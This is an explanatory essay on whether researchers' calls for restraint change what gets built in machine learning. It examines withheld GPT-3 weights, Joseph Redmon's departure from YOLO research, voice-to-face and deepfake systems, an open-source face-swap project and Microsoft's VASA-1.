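# Do researchers' calls for restraint change what gets built in machine learning?

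## What counts as restraint, and how its effect can be measured

An appeal for restraint is a request by researchers, public or private, that someone drop a piece of work, keep it unreleased or do it differently. In machine learning, programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, and the resulting systems can write text, generate faces, imitate voices and find flaws in software. Researchers in the field have traditionally published almost everything, often including the finished systems. Since the late 2010s, a number of them have objected to parts of this practice. Some quit research areas or kept models back, while others signed open letters or pressed conferences to consider the harm a paper might do.

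It is hard to establish whether such appeals change what gets built, because nobody observed what would have happened without them. Money, law and bad press often influence a project in the same months as an appeal. Appeals might work best when they lead researchers to give up a project early, but researchers who do so seldom leave a record.

### Forms and outcomes

Restraint comes in four main forms. A researcher can leave a line of work, in which case the field loses one person's labour, and more only if others follow. A developer can withhold a result (a model, its code or its method), permanently or for some months, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers can ask other people to stop, usually in an open letter to laboratories they have no authority over. And a conference can require authors to consider harm, for example by writing a statement of their paper's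 possible consequences.

Withholding research goes against the norms of machine learning. Respondents to a survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thought that colleagues should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. The survey also found interest in ethics review before publication, and one conference had by then rejected four papers on ethical grounds. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, noted that researchers in computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics have long argued over limits on publication, and proposed criteria for when machine learning researchers should hold back work, such as work on synthetic video or the detection of software vulnerabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that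 disclosure rules are only one tool, since researchers can also choose which projects to work on.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a useful test for restraint. The actor could have expected substantial value from the technology, but passed it up because of downsides that would have fallen on other people. Dropping a project because it does not work or is unprofitable does not count.

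An appeal for restraint may stop a capability, so that nobody offers it under any name. It may delay the capability, so that some group gets it later than it otherwise would have. It may change the system that is released, for example by adding a consent check or a watermark. Or there may be no observable change, which is a weaker finding than "no effect" because a delay of a few weeks would be undetectable amid the ordinary variation in release dates.

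Whether a system counts as abandoned can depend on where and when one looks. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents for systems that organisations had abandoned, but excluded many candidates because the system was still active. Some of these would have looked like successes for restraint in the week of the announcement. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but then continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. Malta halted a video surveillance programme, then appointed a new board for it years later.

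### What it takes to copy a model

The effect of withholding depends on which part of a model the developer withholds. To build a large language model, a developer first chooses a method, which includes the layout of the calculation and a set of tuning values called hyperparameters. It then collects and cleans a great deal of text and writes code that spreads the calculation over many chips. Finally, it trains the model. During training, the program predicts a piece of text, measures its error, slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, and repeats this for weeks. The final values of these numbers are called the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model, which costs far less than training it.

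For someone who only wants to use a model, then, the weights matter most. Under hosted access, they stay on the developer's servers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. None of this is reversible. But not everyone can run a published model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended using at least 64 specialised chips to run them.

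If the weights stay private, a rival has to train its own model. The most detailed attempt to say how much each missing part slows such a rival concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020 and offered only through hosted access. Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* gives these estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

- OpenAI published its hyperparameters. That saved a copier about 8% of the computing cost (1% to 20%), or some $440,000.
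- OpenAI kept its training code. Had it published the code, EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time contributors, would have finished its own model GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (one to six months). Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks).
- The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, cost EleutherAI about four weeks (one to ten).

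These are one analyst's best guesses about the years 2020 to 2022, and the intervals are wide, but the contrast between EleutherAI and Meta is still informative. The same missing code delayed EleutherAI, a small group, about four times as long as Meta, a large company with experienced engineers who could write their own.

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies computing power as the biggest obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Most people lack computing power without any developer having to withhold it. EleutherAI overcame this obstacle because CoreWeave, a cloud company, let it use chips for free.

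Knowing that something works can also help rivals build it. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build their own GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, they seem to have lacked the insight into how useful such a model would be and how predictably it would improve with size. OpenAI published that insight in the GPT-3 paper, so keeping the weights private did little to hold back these two rivals.

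### Why a gap is not a delay

In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Meta released OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. It was the first comparable system that outsiders could get. The delay caused by OpenAI's secrecy could be very different from two years, because delay is the difference between the date a group got the capability and the date it would have got it if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-3.

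By Cottier's figures, Meta took 78 days to build OPT-175B and another four months to publish it. That leaves well over a year after GPT-3's release when Meta was not working on its copy, and having OpenAI's code would not have shortened that period. But researchers who wanted to download weights would have had no wait if OpenAI had published GPT-3's in May 2020, so for them nearly the whole gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B counts as delay. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to restraint, because OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3. If it would have kept the weights private for commercial reasons anyway, worry about misuse added nothing to the delay.

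Withholding can also shorten the gap, since some substitutes are built partly because the original is closed. Meta said in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access was holding back research on the flaws of such models, and BigScience, which built the open model BLOOM, gave much the same reason for its project. Other substitutes would have appeared anyway, through what *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* calls multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same result independently, often by drawing on the same earlier work.

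Cottier tried to estimate the missing comparison for GPT-3 by asking when the field would have expected such a model. Extending the trend in training computation gave June 2022, two years after GPT-3 actually appeared. Allowing for leading systems that use ten times the computation of the trend cut the lag to two months. A researcher at a safety laboratory guessed a year. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20% and concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months early (5 to 17). Because the estimates range from two months to two years, the result depends heavily on the weights. Cottier separately guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months (1 to 18), but couldn't say whether the paper, inside information or the publicity was responsible. If that guess is about right, total secrecy might have held those two back by half a year.

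Gaps are much easier to measure, and by late 2026 they are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as a given open-weight model to when that model's weights became public. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months for early 2026 on its own index. The gap is somewhat longer for hacking skills. AISI measured four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months as of October.

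Such figures work best as a rough upper limit on how long one developer can expect to delay a downloadable equivalent by not publishing weights, counted from the day it opens hosted access. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and any such months would be added to these figures.

### Projects that leave no trace

All of this concerns finished systems, and abandoned ones are much harder to count. Of the 2,109 entries in the database that Chappidi and Singh searched, only 91 described a system that its owner had abandoned, and 77 of those systems were already in use. These numbers reflect what reaches the news more than how often developers stop. Ethical concerns figured in 81 of the 91 cases. When Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners directly, ethical concerns came up in three of 17 projects and technical difficulties in 14. The survey is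 tiny, and five of the 17 projects went ahead even though the respondent thought they shouldn't have, but it suggests that most unpublicized cancellations have little to do with ethical concerns.

Stated motives can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) describes a related error in how people interpret the history of weapons and other technologies. Once a state has given a technology up, people tend to conclude that it was never viable, even where fear of the risks or a treaty played a part. The record can therefore hide cases where restraint worked, including any projects that researchers never started. It can also exaggerate the effect of restraint when an organisation drops a failing product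 during an ethical controversy.

### Delay depends on who is waiting

A single estimate of the delay, even if perfect, would average over people in very different positions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these differences mathematically. In the model, a laboratory restricts access to a system that could be used for both attack and defence. Well-resourced attackers and scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, look for a substitute. They may develop one, steal or leak the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor's release.

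Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate r per year, so its chance of success in the coming week doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The waiting time therefore follows an exponential distribution. The average wait is 1/r years, and the probability of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders.

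| | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance by 6 months | Chance by 1 year | Chance by 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 38% | 61% | 85% |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 30% | 50% | 75% |

Withholding here makes defenders wait, on average, four and a half months longer than the attackers it targets. At these rates, the defenders still get what was withheld before the attackers do about 42% of the time.

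The rates of independent routes add up, so closing one of them may achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.55 from competitors' releases, 0.30 from resold access and 0.10 from theft. Perfect security against theft would lower the total to 0.85 and lengthen their average wait by about six weeks, from 1.05 to 1.18 years.

The same analysis also supports withholding in some cases. Commey includes another group, opportunists who would misuse a model if it were easily available but would not look for a substitute. Their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, so withholding denies them nearly the whole capability for as long as it lasts. The comparison between attackers and defenders can also reverse. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, immediate release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers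 as to defenders after one year.

Nobody knows the true rates. Commey labels the baseline values "illustrative assumptions" and lists the time that sophisticated actors need to find a substitute among six unmeasured quantities. Cottier's guesses about EleutherAI and Meta are about the closest we have to evidence that delay differs by actor, but both are well-meaning builders, not attackers. Commey also acknowledges that independent waits are a strong assumption. Waits can end together, as they did when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 and every group that could run them gained a substitute on the same day.

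## Joseph Redmon's departure from computer vision

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, announced that he had stopped doing research in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. Redmon had created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures and video, and he objected to its military uses and to the threat such programs posed to privacy. About two months later, other developers released a new and better version. Clark (2020), in the newsletter issue *Import AI 201*, used the episode to illustrate how tricky it is to control such technology. Redmon's exit probably had little effect on what got built, but the two-month gap is poor evidence for that.

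### How YOLO finds objects

Object detection is the task of marking every object of certain kinds in an image with a box and a label, such as "person" or "car". Before YOLO, most detectors did this in several slow stages. R-CNN, a leading method, started from about 2,000 candidate regions per image, ran a classifier on each and then cleaned up the results. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced YOLO, reports that this took more than 40 seconds per image.

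YOLO finds and classifies objects in one pass through one neural network. The original version resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. For each cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes and 20 probabilities, one for each type of object in the training data. Each box has four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence. That makes 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image.

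The confidence number estimates the chance that a box contains an object, multiplied by how well the box fits. Fit is the area the predicted box shares with the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. Multiplying the confidence by the probability of "car" gives the box's score as a car. The program then discards boxes with low scores and can remove duplicates.

YOLO processed 45 images a second on a single graphics card, and a smaller version processed 155. Thirty a second is enough for live video. The first YOLO was less accurate than the best slow detectors and had trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. But even the smaller version was more than twice as accurate as earlier real-time systems.

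YOLO suited surveillance and military use because an operator could run it on a live camera feed with one graphics card and locate people and vehicles with a delay of under 25 milliseconds. Users could also retrain it on labelled pictures to detect other things, such as tanks. Redmon and his colleagues put the code and several trained models online for anyone to download.

The third version, YOLOv3, was better at detecting small objects, which is useful for aerial images. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported that it took 51 milliseconds per image, while a rival with about the same accuracy on one common measure took 198. Eight months after its release, *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) compared it with another detector for spotting cars from drones, a technique that could be used for traffic surveys or air strikes.

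### From misgivings to exit

The YOLOv3 paper is mostly a jokey technical report, but it closes by asking what people will do with object detectors. Redmon and his adviser, Farhadi, remark with heavy sarcasm that the technology is in good hands, since many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook and the military pays for much of the rest. According to a footnote, the author's own funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and Google. They hope most users are doing harmless things like counting zebras in a national park, but write that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

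They published the code anyway. *ImportAI 88* (2018) pointed out that such a broadly useful tool would also attract bad actors, and that the closing passage showed the tool's creators knew this.

Redmon was more specific later that year in a TEDx talk, *Computers can see. Now what?* (Redmon, 2018), which questioned the ethics of research that the military wanted for drone warfare. According to *Code No Evil*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, he told the audience he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets. In November 2019, he returned to the subject in Raw Data's podcast episode *Training Computers to See*, which was about applications of his work that might be used to kill.

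Redmon announced his departure in reply to a question on Twitter. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had just told authors to describe the possible social consequences of their papers. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of when somebody should decide not to submit a paper because of such consequences. Redmon offered his own case in a tweet of 20 February 2020, which The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces. He wrote that he had loved the work, but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

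Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* describes how the exchange continued. Grosse argued that predicting AI's effects on society takes expertise, and that specialists should do it instead of people writing papers. Redmon thought this was a really bad argument for excusing researchers from considering the effects of their own work. He also said he felt some humiliation at having once believed that science was apolitical and that research was good whatever its subject.

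Accounts of the exchange differ on how much of the field Redmon was condemning. *Code No Evil* applies his phrase "almost no upside and enormous downside risk" to all of computer vision. In Synced's account, he was weighing the upside and downside of facial recognition. The narrower version fits better with his later return to work on images.

### The versions that followed

Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao published the next version, *YOLOv4*, in April 2020. Alexey Bochkovskiy had already built the Windows version of YOLO. The new detector kept the final stage of YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and labels, and combined it with a modified form of YOLOv3's main network and a large collection of training techniques, many of them from other groups. On COCO, a standard collection of test images, its average precision was 43.5%, compared with 33.0% for YOLOv3. Training it took only a single graphics card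 of the kind sold for video games.

Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* reported that users were relieved. It praised the release as a success for open-source software because others could maintain a tool after its creator abandoned it.

By mid-June another developer had released YOLOv5, rewritten for the programming framework PyTorch. Clark reported that people disputed its benchmarks and its right to the name. However, nobody needed Redmon's permission to use the design or the name. *YOLOX* (2021) introduced another successor. The numbering had reached YOLOv10 by the summer of 2024 and has continued since.

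YOLO's uses have also multiplied. Another review, *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), covers applications in farming, much the kind of use Redmon had hoped for. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) counts YOLO among the most widely used real-time detectors and lists video surveillance among its applications, along with self-driving cars and robotics.

Redmon's last version, YOLOv3, also stayed popular. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of detection systems with the same main title as the farming one, described it as still the most popular of the series six years after its release. Leaving the field did not let Redmon take back the code and trained models that people had already downloaded.

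### Why two months is the wrong interval

Redmon had stopped AI research before he announced it in the tweet, so the two months between the tweet and YOLOv4 don't measure the effect of his exit. On his website, he dates his departure to the period after YOLOv3, and his list of publications has nothing between 2018 and 2026. By the time of the announcement, he was working in a programming languages lab. The exact date is unclear, and the change may have been gradual, since the YOLOv3 paper already describes a year without much research.

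YOLOv4 was probably well under way by February 2020 too. It uses a network design that Wang and Liao had developed with others in a separate project, and the paper reports tests of many combinations of techniques. Two months would have been very little time for all that. So the tweet probably didn't prompt the project, and the speed of the release is weak evidence of how quickly the field could replace someone who left.

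A somewhat better comparison starts from YOLOv3. The first three versions appeared between June 2015 and April 2018, on average 17 months apart. At that pace, a fourth would have appeared around September 2019, about seven months before YOLOv4. That gap could be a rough estimate of the delay, though it rests on only two intervals, and Redmon's output might have slowed for other reasons. He wrote in the YOLOv3 paper that he had spent much of the previous year on Twitter.

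Even a seven-month delay would have postponed only an improvement in detectors. During that time anyone could still use YOLOv3, and other groups were improving rival systems. One of them, EfficientDet, was about as accurate as YOLOv4 but ran at half the speed.

People who wanted to continue Redmon's work faced almost none of the obstacles that slowed GPT-3's imitators. The method, the code and the trained weights were all public, and people could train the program on a gaming card. The only other thing they needed was skilled labour, and several groups had plenty of it. Redmon and Farhadi had said of YOLOv3, "We mostly took good ideas from other people." If they were not just being modest, others could do the same with newer ideas.

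Redmon's departure might have had more effect if he had left earlier. In 2015 YOLO was far more accurate than other real-time detectors, so if he had dropped the project then, the field might have waited longer for something comparable, though nobody knows how long. But he says he saw the harm only once people were using the work. By then, leaving removed only his future contributions, which were probably much less useful to an army than the program it already had.

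### Did anyone follow?

One researcher's exit could still matter if it persuaded others. Redmon seems to have meant something like this when he said that facial recognition would not get built if enough researchers thought about its broader impact. His claim concerns many people acting together, so a single departure neither confirms nor refutes it.

There is little evidence that Redmon's departure changed what other researchers or institutions did. Press reports from 2020 describe sympathy and criticism, but they name no researcher who left computer vision because of him and no laboratory or funder that changed its policy. The NeurIPS rule came before his departure, so it was not a result of it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, but Clark attributed this mainly to the politics of the moment and to several years of research on bias in such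 systems. Some people may have quietly chosen another subject after reading his tweet, but they would not appear in any of these sources.

Much of the criticism concerned tactics. Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving. Others suggested that he work only on medical images. The Batch argued that opting out may be less effective than staying to help shape the field.

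The objection has some force, since a person who leaves gives up a say in what colleagues do next. But Redmon had already tried raising awareness, in a widely read paper and a public talk, while still publishing improvements to the detector. This does not seem to have restrained anyone, and the improvements were useful to the armies he was warning about. His announcement at least brought his warning to more people. The Decoder reported both the sympathy and the criticism, and expected that his retirement would not hold back AI research.

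### Redmon's return to research

Redmon is now a research scientist at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He works on OlmoEarth, a family of models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. The OlmoEarth paper appeared in 2026 at CVPR, the computer vision conference where he had presented the original YOLO ten years earlier. He thus returned to the field after a gap of about eight years in publishing, to work for users he had chosen. Critics had proposed something similar when they pointed him to medical imaging.

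On 26 April 2026 Redmon also gave a keynote, "The Real AI Alignment Problem", at AI for Peace, a workshop on military uses of AI held in Rio de Janeiro during ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In an introduction on his website, he writes that the talk draws on his thinking since he left the field and that none of its ideas are original. He calls such discussions "super important", especially at a large conference, and hopes for many more. He does not say there what an individual researcher owes, though he had been blunt about this in 2018 and 2020. But the workshop's programme also lists him on the closing panel, on how scientists can organise and respond.

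The workshop's organisers invited Redmon as a speaker but did not cite his exit as a reason for the event. In their call for papers, almost six years after his announcement, they wrote that the main machine learning conferences still had no formal space for researchers to discuss the use of their work in weapons (AI for Peace, 2025). Garcia, Impett and colleagues, in *AI for Peace*, now list a second venue for the workshop, NeurIPS 2026.

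## Face generation and deepfakes

By the time Redmon protested, armies could already download his detector. The dispute over face generation started at an earlier stage, while academics were still publishing the main methods. The worry was deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Some researchers asked colleagues to stop, others proposed safer ways to publish, and Microsoft did not release one of its systems. But pressure from the websites that host such software, and from the companies that handle their payments, led to the clearest changes.

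### How software makes and swaps faces

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's images, and outputs the probability that it is a photograph. Training alternates between two steps, many thousands of times:

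1. The program shows the discriminator a batch of photographs and a batch of generated faces, then adjusts it to give higher probabilities to the photographs and lower ones to the fakes.
2. The program leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator so that its faces get higher probabilities.

If D(f) is the discriminator's output for image f, the first step increases log D(f) for photographs and log(1 − D(f)) for generated faces. The second step increases log D(f) for generated faces. The program can calculate which small change to each number inside the generator would raise the discriminator's output, so nobody has to specify what a nose looks like. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator, and the generator produces a new face from each new list of random numbers.

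Such faces usually belong to no real person, but a deepfake has to show a particular one. In 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available program for making deepfakes, which used a different design. It has one encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and two decoders, which turn codes back into pictures. To put Bob's face on Alice's body, a user collects hundreds of pictures of each. The program trains the encoder and the first decoder to reproduce Alice's pictures, and the same encoder with the second decoder to reproduce Bob's.

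Because the same encoder handles both people's pictures, its codes mainly hold what varies in both sets, such as expression, lighting and head angle. Each decoder supplies one person's identity. The user then runs a video of Alice through the encoder but sends the codes to Bob's decoder, which draws Bob with Alice's expression. The program pastes each new face into the video frame and blends the edges.

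### Drawing a face from a voice

In May 2019 two American groups published systems that draw a speaker's face from a recording. *Speech2Face* (Oh, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) used an existing face recognition network that converts any photograph of a face into 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained a second network to predict those numbers from up to six seconds of speech, using 1.7 million pairs of voices and faces from YouTube videos. A separate decoder turned the predicted numbers into a front-facing portrait with a neutral expression.

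The network learned to draw speakers' gender and ethnicity without being given either, because both correlate with how people sound. A commercial face analysis service gave the portrait and the real face the same gender label 94% of the time. Its ethnicity labels agreed fairly well for people it classed as white or Asian, and less well for those it classed as black or Indian, who were rarer in the training videos. Face shape was much harder to predict. The correlation between the portraits and pictures reconstructed from the real faces was 0.11 for jaw width and 0.35 for nose width, which means nose width in the portraits accounted for about 12% of the variation.

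*Reconstructing faces from voices* (Wen, Singh and Raj, 2019) used a GAN whose generator received 64 numbers summarising a voice instead of random numbers. A third network, a classifier, identified which of the 924 speakers in the training set a face belonged to. The generator was trained to produce faces that the discriminator classed as real and the classifier matched to the right speaker. The generated face had the speaker's gender 96.5% of the time on voices from new people.

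In their other test, the program had to decide whether a generated face belonged to the real speaker or an impostor. It was right 76% of the time when the impostor could be of either gender, but only 60% when both people had the same gender. Guessing would score 50%. Most of what the generated faces conveyed about identity was therefore gender. An earlier system that matched voices to faces without generating images scored 71% on the same-gender version.

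These results support a common objection to such systems, that they guess a person's demographic group and present the guess as a portrait. Oh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their paper's ethics section. They explain that the method produces average-looking faces and cannot recover anyone's identity, and they recommend that anyone who further develops or uses it check that the training data represents the intended users and collect broader data if it does not. But better data would not help a speaker whose voice is unusual for their group. The system gave some boys with high voices female features. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Generates Humans’ Faces Based on Their Voices*, it drew an Asian man correctly when he spoke Chinese but as a white man when he spoke English. Jane C. Hu, in New America's *Should Researchers Be Allowed to Use YouTube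 Videos and Tweets?* (2019), describes people making the same mistake on the phone when they hear Hu's unaccented English.

The paper also drew a complaint about consent. Nick Sullivan, then head of cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, was surprised to find his photograph among its examples. He accepted that the researchers could not realistically contact everyone in such a large dataset, but thought it would have been polite to ask someone they had singled out.

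Other critics objected to the task itself. After the NeurIPS conference accepted the GAN paper later in 2019, Alex Hanna, a sociologist then working on AI ethics at Google, called such work transphobic on Twitter and asked computer scientists to stop. In an earlier interview study, thirteen transgender people had overwhelmingly negative views of automatic gender recognition and doubted that software could recognise something so subjective. *Beyond the binary* (2024) makes a related point about speech research in general, where the category of male voices includes those of most cisgender men, some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people.

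The conference's reviewers do not seem to have had ethical concerns. The published summary of their decision, NeurIPS's *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), does not mention ethics. It calls the method "very novel" and records that one reviewer moved from weak rejection to acceptance after the authors supplied more information.

Research on generating faces from speech continued. Raj (2019) had already linked to the code on 12 June 2019 in *Reconstructing faces from voices*, a message to a mailing list, about two weeks after announcing the paper there. A year later, *Speech Fusion to Face* (2020) described speech-to-face as an emerging topic and offered methods for improving the pictures. Neither of the 2019 systems seems to have become a well-known product, although Oh and colleagues had suggested using theirs to attach a face to a phone call. The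 systems' limited accuracy could explain this even if the critics had no influence, since few callers would want a picture that gets little right beyond gender, age and, for some groups, ethnicity.

The 2019 objections did not end gender inference from voices, which has meanwhile appeared in general-purpose products. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested deployed systems that answer speech with speech. When speakers talked about a topic that went against a gender stereotype, a model tended to infer their gender from the topic instead of the voice, and it misgendered most of them in all three languages. The paper calls classifying gender by voice "ethically problematic" and suggests suppressing such guesses when nobody has asked for them.

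### The argument over synthesis research

The argument over academics who built tools for manipulating video was larger than the one over voice-to-face systems. In 2018 Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting forged images who was then at Dartmouth College, called the increasingly accessible tools for faking video a "deadly virus". For its article *Why academics are creating deepfakes*, Axios raised the issue with several academics whose research could help people make deepfakes, and two replied.

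Caroline Chan, a graduate student at MIT, built a system that simulates body movements in video. Aayush Bansal, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, developed a way to replace one person's face with another's. Both argued that research on synthesis also improves detection of fakes, and Chan said her group had worked on detection. Researchers also pointed to uses in film, dubbing, virtual reality and the training of self-driving cars.

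The argument from detection is right that somebody has to make forgeries, because detectors learn from examples of them. But a laboratory can give finished fakes to the people building detectors without publishing the program that made them. Chan added that the new methods learn what real data looks like and so are very good at spotting fakes. In a GAN, the discriminator does the spotting, but training pushes the generator towards images that its own discriminator cannot distinguish from photographs. The better the training goes, the less useful that discriminator is for detecting that generator's fakes.

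Farid was warning the public more than making a specific request. Aviv Ovadya, founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher on AI policy, made detailed proposals in a 2019 paper on synthetic media research. They treated publication as several decisions. A laboratory can describe an idea but withhold the code, or publish the code but withhold the trained weights. It can release its work immediately, after a fixed delay or once some event has happened. It can give access to everyone, to people who apply or to a trusted group. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not prescribe one arrangement for all research.

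In an essay in MIT Technology Review, Ovadya proposed safeguards for the tools themselves. A developer can vet its users, as the video company Synthesia did by working only with approved business clients. It can also limit what a tool produces, for example by letting users animate only certain faces or voices. For more general tools, Ovadya wanted watermarks, usage logs, and standard labels that disclose synthetic content. He urged funders to reject projects that made no attempt to prevent misuse, and app stores to require safeguards by default.

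Ovadya granted that the technology would probably get made anyway, but argued that people could still influence how and when. He said many of the measures might buy "only a little more time". Influencing how and when the technology is made is a more modest and more plausible goal than stopping deepfakes. But the companies he named had already adopted their limits, so they are evidence that a business can operate with such safeguards, not that his appeal led anyone to introduce them.

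He also recognised that safeguards work best in hosted services, where users never see the source code. He thought they could still help somewhat in open-source tools, because many people with bad intentions would lack the skill to remove them. One of the main open-source deepfake projects considered and rejected this idea.

### An open-source project and its limits

For the 2022 paper *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved in a project, which they do not name, that develops free face-swapping software. They chose the project because its leaders had taken an unusually public stand on ethics, which makes it a favourable case for restraint. Its original leader had copied the anonymous program from Reddit, and later leaders rewrote it.

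The participants included developers, moderators and both amateur and professional users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and they typically had two years' experience with AI. Most interviews took about an hour, and two took place by text chat. The researchers also observed discussions in the project's chat rooms, where more than 500 people were often online at once.

The project's leaders said they would not support pornography made without consent or other unethical uses. In practice, this meant withholding advice from experienced users, which was valuable because face-swapping software was hard to set up. The leaders banned people who asked for help making pornography, and the welcome message in the project's chat server warned that even discussing sexual content would lead to an immediate ban. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader told the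 interviewers, adding that people who used the software that way were not going to tell him.

They had considered stronger measures, including a filter that would recognise pornographic images and stop the program, and a visible or hidden watermark that would identify a video as fake. They built neither, mainly because anyone could delete a few lines from the public code and share the result. One leader feared that such measures would make things worse by driving users to an unrestricted copy with no moderators or ethical rules. A few participants also objected on principle to interfering with what people do on their own computers.

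The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program for any purpose, provided that published versions carry the same licence. A leader lamented that this left the team with very limited control. As Widder and colleagues point out, the team had chosen the licence itself, and this leader had taken part in the decision. By the time of the interviews, the team could no longer easily change the licence, because it would have needed the agreement of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

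At least one participant doubted that a filter was pointless. He said that people who want to make abusive videos mostly care about the result, not how the software works, so a restriction in the code could stop many of them, though not skilled programmers. This matches the distinction between opportunists and determined attackers in Commey's model of withholding. The leaders judged the filter by whether the most capable users could defeat it, although its main benefit would have been to stop the least capable.

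The leaders made other choices that favoured the software over the ban. One leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him fix faults. The team was also working to make its fakes more realistic and easier to produce, although several participants had said that the fakes' poor quality and the difficulty of making them protected the public.

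Outside pressure had more visible effects on the project than appeals to conscience. After the press linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its code behind a login page, and the chat service Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the project wrote its public ethics statements because it had been blocked and delisted. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition for getting the login page removed.

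The platforms changed the project's community and public image, but apparently not the software. A rival project linked to a pornography site from its GitHub page and, according to the leaders, had not faced the same restrictions. The study covers one project and relies mostly on what its members said about themselves. It also leaves out people who had left or never joined because of ethical concerns.

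### Microsoft's decision on VASA-1

An open-source team gives up control of its work when it publishes, but Microsoft still had control of VASA-1 when its researchers described it in April 2024. VASA-1 makes a video of a talking head from one photograph and a recording of speech. One component separates the person's appearance from their movements, a second generates a sequence of facial expressions and head motions to fit the speech, and a third draws that sequence with the face from the photograph. The videos were 512 by 512 pixels, and VASA-1 could produce up to 40 frames a second, fast enough for a live call.

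Microsoft said it would not release a demonstration, a product or further technical details until it was certain people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulation. But it had published the general design, so it was mainly withholding code and weights.

Substitutes for VASA-1 were already available or came soon afterwards. The code for SadTalker, an older and less convincing system for the same task, had been public since 2023. In June 2024, two months after VASA-1, a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai published the code and weights of Hallo, which also animates a single portrait from speech. Hallo was too slow for live conversation, but Ditto, from the Chinese company Ant Group, was fast enough, and its code and weights came out in early 2025.

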